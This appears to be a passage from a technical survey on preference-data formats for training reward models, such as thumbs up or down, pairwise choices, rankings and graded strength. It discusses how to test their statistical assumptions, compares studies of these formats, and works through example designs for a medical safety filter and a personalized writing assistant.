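Thresholds that vary by prompt are harder to detect, because a good cover letter can't serve as an anchor for a programming question. Anchors can show that one group of raters is stricter about code than another group. To learn whether all raters are stricter about code than about cover letters, the developer needs an outside standard or must ask raters to compare responses across prompts.

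These checks are necessary even when raters mostly agree. In *Rating the Raters*, nine AI models mostly agreed about how strongly comments called for violence, but a higher answer on the five-point scale didn't reliably require a more hateful comment. The models' ratings also depended on the order of the questions and on which group a comment targeted.

### Comparing rankings with separate picks

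If people rank responses by repeatedly picking the best one left, the responses they rank first should match those picked by people who choose only the best. A developer can check this by randomly assigning half the raters to rank a batch of responses and the other half to pick the best one. A mismatch suggests that ranking changes the top choice, for example because some raters start from the worst response. *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of ranked preferences, includes both full rankings and top choices.

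Passing this check supports only the top of the ranking. In the example of 100 raters, first places and picks match, with 40 for A, 25 for B and 35 for C. But all 40 raters who rank A first put B second. Under the Plackett-Luce model, B should beat C as often among those 40 raters as among all 100, yet the rates are 100 percent and 65 percent. A developer should also check whether the order of the lower responses depends on which response came first. If it does, groups of raters with different tastes are a likely cause, and a mixture of Plackett-Luce models may fit better.

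### When two formats disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and choices lead to the same preferences. Thirteen people rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better response in each pair or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They compared the two formats on 500 pairs, treating the response with the higher rating as preferred.

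| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both formats | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on only 40.6 percent of pairs. Unrelated formats with the same totals for each answer would have agreed on about 33 percent. Most conflicts involved a tie in one format, but even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

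The study can't show how much of this the format caused, because different people answered the two questions. Even people answering the same paired question agreed only 62.7 percent of the time, counting a case where only one of them declared a tie as half an agreement. When people rated both responses side by side, their ratings still conflicted with the separate ratings for 58 percent of pairs. That could mean that seeing the other response changes a rating, that ratings are very noisy, or both.

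The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to select the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, the chatbot's win rate rose from 33.9 to 39.2 percent with a reward model trained on ratings, and to 45.1 percent with one trained on choices. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on choices. A developer who tests a model in the format used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

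Newer AI judges show a similar conflict. Feng and colleagues had 13 models score answers separately and also choose between them in pairs. Each model's scores matched its choices 46 to 78 percent of the time when the answers came from models of different ability, and at most 42 percent of the time when one model had written them all. The mismatch may arise partly because the judges' criteria change from one judgment to the next. In a separate test of paired choices, judges sometimes reversed their choice when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Having a judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair reduced these reversals by 16.1 percent.

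To measure how format affects people's answers, a developer should ask the same raters the same questions in both formats, in random order and several days apart. Some raters should also answer twice in the same format, because people are inconsistent even when the question doesn't change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed this with repeated comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues had annotators rate the harm of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 for 29 percent of pairs. If 30 percent of preferences reverse between formats and 20 percent reverse within each, the format accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

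If the formats still conflict, collecting more labels won't show which one is right. The developer has to decide which format's question is closer to how people will use the chatbot, and shouldn't fit both kinds of label to one utility scale.

### Testing with one label per pair

Most of these tests need win rates, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. In those datasets, a single cycle doesn't prove that any rater's preferences are cyclic. If three responses are equally good and a different rater judges each pair, the labels will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets rarely ask the same rater about the same response twice, so a rater's consistency can't be measured afterward.

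Collecting more of the usual data may not show whether a format's assumptions hold. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that a test that reliably detects every kind of violation of independence needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which violations would do the most harm and test for those. Passing a test with few labels is weak evidence that the assumption holds, because the test might have missed a serious violation.

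A developer can test sparse data by combining many prompts that have the same structure. Suppose each prompt has a formal, a casual and a technical response, and a different rater judges each of the three pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles in the two directions are equally likely for every prompt, even if the utilities vary between prompts. The developer can count the cycles in each direction across all the prompts and compare the totals. With the win rates from the example of 100 raters, 15.6 percent of prompts would produce a cycle in one direction and 8.4 percent in the other. About 350 prompts, or 1,050 labels, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

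Developers can also group new pairs by the reward model's predictions. Among pairs where the model gives the favored response a 73 percent chance of winning, that response should win about 73 percent of the time. This works with one label per pair, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Checking different topics separately, or long and short responses, makes that less likely. For a finer check, the developer needs to set aside part of the labeling budget to have many people judge a small set of responses, with some people judging them more than once.

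## Choosing one format or combining several

Some formats can't reach a developer's target, and the others reach it only if certain assumptions hold. The table lists those assumptions for each of the four targets.

| Format | Order for one prompt | Size of the differences | Good enough or not | Average across prompts or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Strict and lenient raters see the same mix of responses | The noise also has the assumed shape | Raters use the threshold the developer wants, and everyone asked gives a label | Both models face the same prompts and thresholds, with equal noise everywhere |
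| Better of two | One score per response explains the win rates | Noise is independent, with the same size and a known shape for every pair | Impossible without a "both are bad" option | Noise is equal for every prompt and rater |
| Best of a batch | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The same, with equal noise in every batch | Impossible unless raters can reject the batch | The same, with equal noise for every prompt and rater |
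| Full ranking | As for pairs, if the developer splits the ranking | Noise stays the same from first place to last | Impossible without a "good enough" marker | The same, with equal noise for every prompt and rater |

The last column also requires raters with similar preferences, or several labels from each rater, because pooled labels don't show how strongly people on each side feel.

A false assumption does more damage in some formats than in others. Thumbs can reverse the order of two responses without any sign of the error if strict raters happen to see the better one. In the example of 100 raters, the order from picks contradicted the majority in all three pairs. Pairs are safer for finding the order, because a developer with enough labels can check the fitted scores against each pair's win rate. Rankings allow the same check once the developer splits them into pairs, although one careless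 ranking contains many false comparisons.

### What a rater's time buys

Suppose a rater reads four responses that are about equally good. Assuming the logistic models are true, the table shows how many separate paired comparisons would give as much information about the differences between the responses as each kind of label.

| Labels | Worth in comparisons |
|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 2.0 |
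| Four thumbs, responses near the threshold | 1.5 |
| Four thumbs, responses with 95% approval | 0.3 |
| One best pick | 1.5 |
| One full ranking | 3.8 |

Ranking the four responses is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 1.9 times as long as judging two pairs. That is likely for long answers, where reading takes most of the time, but less likely for images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rankings as more informative than pairs but more expensive to label. Once a rater has read all four responses, giving each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes only a few more seconds.

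Formats can require different amounts of work from raters even when an experiment uses the same number of labels for each. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained simulated robots on ratings and compared their method with four others, three of which used comparisons. Their method learned significantly faster than all four in three of six tasks and reached higher final scores in four of the tasks. Each comparison showed two clips, so a person giving comparisons would have had to watch twice as many clips for the same number of labels. But the labels were simulated, and the methods also differed in when they collected labels and which clips they showed, so the format may not explain the whole advantage.

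Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate robot clips. They put their workload at 2.05 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that rating was easy, but not whether it was easier than comparing, because nobody compared clips.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison of formats for chatbots. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better response, with no option to declare a tie, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

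The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, partly because the same people gave both labels in one sitting. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time, so the choices captured distinctions that the five-point scale missed.

The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two responses.

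| Training data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Using the strength of the preferences mattered more than choosing between ratings and preferences. Combining ratings and preferences worked best, and exaggerating the changes from the second stage of training raised the score to 94.1.

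RewardBench tests only whether a model puts responses in the right order, so accuracy on it doesn't show whether the model learned how strong people's preferences are or what standards they hold. The model trained on ratings scores responses from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. The rating model is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs a fixed cutoff, despite its lower accuracy.

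The preference data also underrepresent disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three were far apart or averaged about zero. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. The filtering probably removed mistakes, but it also removed pairs on which people's tastes differ.

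### When better recovery doesn't improve training

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated all their labels from a known reward, so they could measure recovery directly. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control tasks, such as making a robot run or a car merge. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two types of judgment about groups of similar situations.

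Ratings and comparisons both recovered the true reward well in most of the robot tasks. But a reward model closer to the true reward didn't reliably train a better robot. In one task, models that matched the true reward poorly still produced nearly expert behavior, while in another, models that matched it well produced poor behavior. A developer should therefore test the trained chatbot as well as the reward model.

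Averaging the six reward models matched the best single format for one robot but did no better than the average format for another. All the labels came from one reward function, so they did not reflect conflicting preferences, whereas human labels might. Pooling formats is evidently not enough to make them complement each other.

### How thumbs and comparisons complete each other

A joint model fits one set of utilities to both comparisons and thumbs, so each format can supply information the other lacks. Suppose comparisons show that A is 1 unit better than B, and B is 1 unit better than C. Their utilities could be 2, 1 and 0, or 12, 11 and 10. Thumbs for C alone are enough to fix the level of all three. If C gets a thumbs up 73 percent of the time, it is 1 unit above the threshold, so B is 2 units above it and A is 3.

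Comparisons can distinguish between responses that nearly everyone approves of. Responses 4 and 5 units above the threshold get a thumbs up 98.2 and 99.3 percent of the time. A developer would need about 1,500 thumbs up or down ratings for each response to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between them, but only about 35 direct comparisons.

Thumbs may be noisier than comparisons, but the developer can estimate how much noisier by collecting both for the same few responses. If the thumbs imply a gap of 0.5 between two responses and the comparisons a gap of 1, the thumbs are twice as noisy. But a joint model of both formats can't correct for approval thresholds that change from prompt to prompt, or for preferences that reverse when raters are asked a different question.

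*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test a model that combines ratings and comparisons. When both labels cost the same and the questions were random, ratings similar to thumbs up or down, comparisons, and an even mix of the two worked about equally well. Mixing helped in a setting where comparisons cost more, a few items were far better than the rest, accuracy on the best items mattered most, and early ratings determined which items to compare. At the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores, weighted toward the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Spending anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

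That budget could cover 1,000 ratings for each of 100 items, far more than a chatbot response would get. The version without ratings also had nothing to guide its choice of pairs, so some of the gain came from choosing better pairs rather than from mixing formats.

In *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026) jointly model ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They show that models of pairs and rankings are restricted cases of this joint model, and report that modeling the qualities together also improves comparisons.

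### Coarse ratings first, close comparisons later

Goldberger and Rudi study how to choose the best few items from a pool on a small budget. Their model treats the threshold as one more item, which the rater compares with the response when giving a thumb:

P(thumbs up for i) = Φ(β₀ × (θᵢ − θ₀))

P(i over j) = Φ(β₁ × (θᵢ − θⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the utility of item i, θ₀ is the threshold, and β₀ and β₁ measure the precision of thumbs and comparisons.

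The unit of the scale is still arbitrary, so Goldberger and Rudi fix it by assuming a value for how widely utilities vary. A developer can then set β₀, β₁ and θ₀ from more familiar quantities: how often a thumb is correct, how often a comparison is correct and what share of items gets a thumbs up.

The algorithm chooses labels one at a time:

1. It estimates each item's utility and how uncertain that estimate is.
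2. It sets a cutoff that the desired number of items should exceed on average.
3. For every possible thumb and comparison, it calculates how much the label would reduce the expected cost of putting items on the wrong side of the cutoff, then divides by the price of the label.
4. It requests the label with the best value and updates its estimates.
5. Near the end of the budget, it switches to the labels most likely to improve the final selection immediately.

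An early version overvalued thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because they show how good the whole pool is, which doesn't help choose the best items in it. The researchers fixed this by letting the cutoff for a thumbs-up move with the utilities.

In the simulations, thumbs were correct 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent. Pools had 10 to 160 items, and the budget allowed four thumbs per item. The algorithm used most of the first half of the budget on thumbs, spreading them widely before concentrating on promising items. It then shifted to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

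The researchers measured how much utility each method lost by selecting the wrong items. Using only thumbs lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much as the adaptive mix. Using only comparisons did about as well as the mix when a comparison cost as much as two thumbs. Raising that cost to three thumbs increased the loss by 57 to 167 percent for comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent for the mix.

A developer may not need the full algorithm to choose the format. A simpler version that split the budget evenly between thumbs and comparisons did worse in 22 of 24 settings, but by no more than 29 percent. Updating after each round of labeling instead of after every label also raised the loss, by 5 to 8 percent with 32 rounds and by 31 to 145 percent with only four.

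The algorithm also depends on a good estimate of raters' accuracy. When thumbs were correct 85 percent of the time and comparisons 90 percent, the loss was 41 percent higher in a pool of 80 items, and 74 percent higher in a pool of 160, than when the algorithm was given those rates. Without them, it gave too much weight to repeated thumbs up and started comparing the items that had them before it had collected enough ratings of the others.

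### Measuring how strong a preference is

If the size of the differences matters, a developer can ask raters how much better one response is, or ask for a price as Whitfill and Slocum did. Developers often don't use all of this detail. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that the makers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two for training and discarded the other two.

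The weighted method in *HelpSteer2-Preference* counts a "much better" label as three "slightly better" labels. In the earlier population, three quarters of raters prefer A by 1 and one quarter prefer B by 4. If everyone always chooses their preferred response, ordinary Bradley-Terry puts A ahead by 1.1. If A's supporters say "slightly better" and B's say "much better", the weighted method gives a tie, which is closer to the true average preference, which favors B by 0.25. This correction assumes that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better", and that all raters use the labels the same way.

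Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each label into a number, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". They assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If 80 percent prefer it, for example, raters could answer "better" 60 percent of the time and "the same" 40 percent. Estimating the 80 percent share would then take three eighths as many labels as with forced choices.

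The assumption fails if everyone slightly prefers A and honestly says so, because the average label is then 0.75 even though 100 percent of people prefer A. To prevent this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response. But annotators would then be predicting other people's choices instead of reporting their own preferences, and the labels would measure agreement rather than importance.

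In their experiments, a small Llama model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7 percent with two label levels to 80.2 percent with three and 81.0 percent with five. A larger reward model supplied labels that met the assumption by design, so the results show that accurate graded labels help, but not that people can provide them.

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption. It sorts each rater's comparisons by a sign of preference strength, such as how quickly she chose, and trains the reward model to give larger differences to the stronger preferences. If speed is the sign, a rater's faster choices must reflect stronger preferences, but her speed doesn't have to show how much stronger they are. Sorting each rater's comparisons separately also keeps a naturally fast rater from appearing to have stronger preferences than a slow one.

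With simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61 to 83 percent as much data. Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers, possibly because the workers were also answering other questions. Using the workers' own statements of how strong their preferences were improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement among four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement requires several labels per pair, and when annotators hold strong opposing preferences, their disagreement looks like a weak preference.

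A model can become more accurate without learning the strengths correctly, so *ResponseRank* introduces a separate measure of how closely the predicted sizes of utility differences track the true ones, regardless of which response is better. The method scored better on this measure in simulations, but nobody can calculate it exactly for real raters because their true utilities are unknown.

### Designing a safety filter

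Suppose a developer wants to block unacceptable answers from a medical chatbot. The developer needs to know whether each answer is good enough, so the simplest suitable format is a thumbs up or down.

The developer first decides how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If showing an unacceptable answer is ten times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the filter should show an answer only if its chance of being acceptable is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. In the threshold model, this means the answer's utility must be more than about 2.3 units above the threshold.

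Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a poor source of labels, because users rate selectively and may approve a dangerous answer that sounds helpful. The developer should instead hire qualified raters and give them a written standard with examples of answers that pass and answers that fail. Every rater should judge the same anchor answers, and the developer should assign the rest at random.

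Most answers will be clearly acceptable or clearly not, so extra labels are most useful near the cutoff. Raters could also compare a doubtful answer with a fixed borderline example, which gives them a visible threshold in place of a private one. Some answers should go to the same rater twice. If 9 percent of labels reject an answer, everyone might be slightly unsure, or a few raters might have noticed a wrong dose. In the second case, the answer should go to an expert instead of being settled by majority vote.

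The developer can then train a model to predict the chance of acceptance. The developer could test the filter by having experts judge 200 new answers that barely pass. If about 9 percent are unacceptable, the estimate of that share will have a standard error of 2 percentage points. Experts should also judge a random sample of blocked answers, and repeat both checks after any training that rewards the chatbot for passing the filter.

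### Designing a writing assistant for different tastes

A writing assistant needs to learn which draft each user would like best, so its developer has to keep each user's labels together. Suppose users give formality weight a and brevity weight b. The developer can show each user four drafts of the same email.

| Draft | Utility |
|---|---|
| Formal and short | a + b |
| Formal and long | a |
| Casual and short | b |
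| Casual and long | 0 |

If a user picks the formal, short draft, both weights are probably positive, which is enough to choose a style when the assistant can provide both qualities. When a formal email has to be long, the assistant also needs to know which quality matters more to the user. The pick doesn't show this, but a full ranking does, because a user who ranks the formal, long draft second must give formality a larger weight (a) than brevity (b).

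The ranking also tests the model. Only 8 of the 24 possible orders are consistent with some pair of weights, so a user who ranks at random will contradict the model two thirds of the time. If many careful users contradict it in the same way, the two qualities may interact. For example, people might like formal emails long but casual ones short.

People's tastes depend on more than two qualities. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes a model that also infers hidden qualities, such as overall style, and lets people value them differently. Items that many people rank similarly get similar hidden qualities. The model splits rankings into pairs, so it can also learn from a user's occasional choices between two drafts.

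Each user will answer only a few questions, so the developer needs to choose them well. Liu and colleagues describe this as an experimental design problem of deciding what to compare and whom to ask. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its pair-selection method, Swiss InfoGain, produces more informative labels on a small budget. But the method is designed to produce a ranking that combines everyone's preferences. A developer who wants to personalize should ask about the pairs that reveal the most about a particular user, such as a long, formal draft and a short, casual one.

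The assistant can start new users with average weights and update them after each choice. It should also occasionally ask whether the user would send the chosen draft, in case all the drafts were bad. The developer can test personalization by holding back one ranking from each user and trying to predict it. If a user's own weights predict it no better than the average weights, the assistant should keep using the average until it has more labels from that user.
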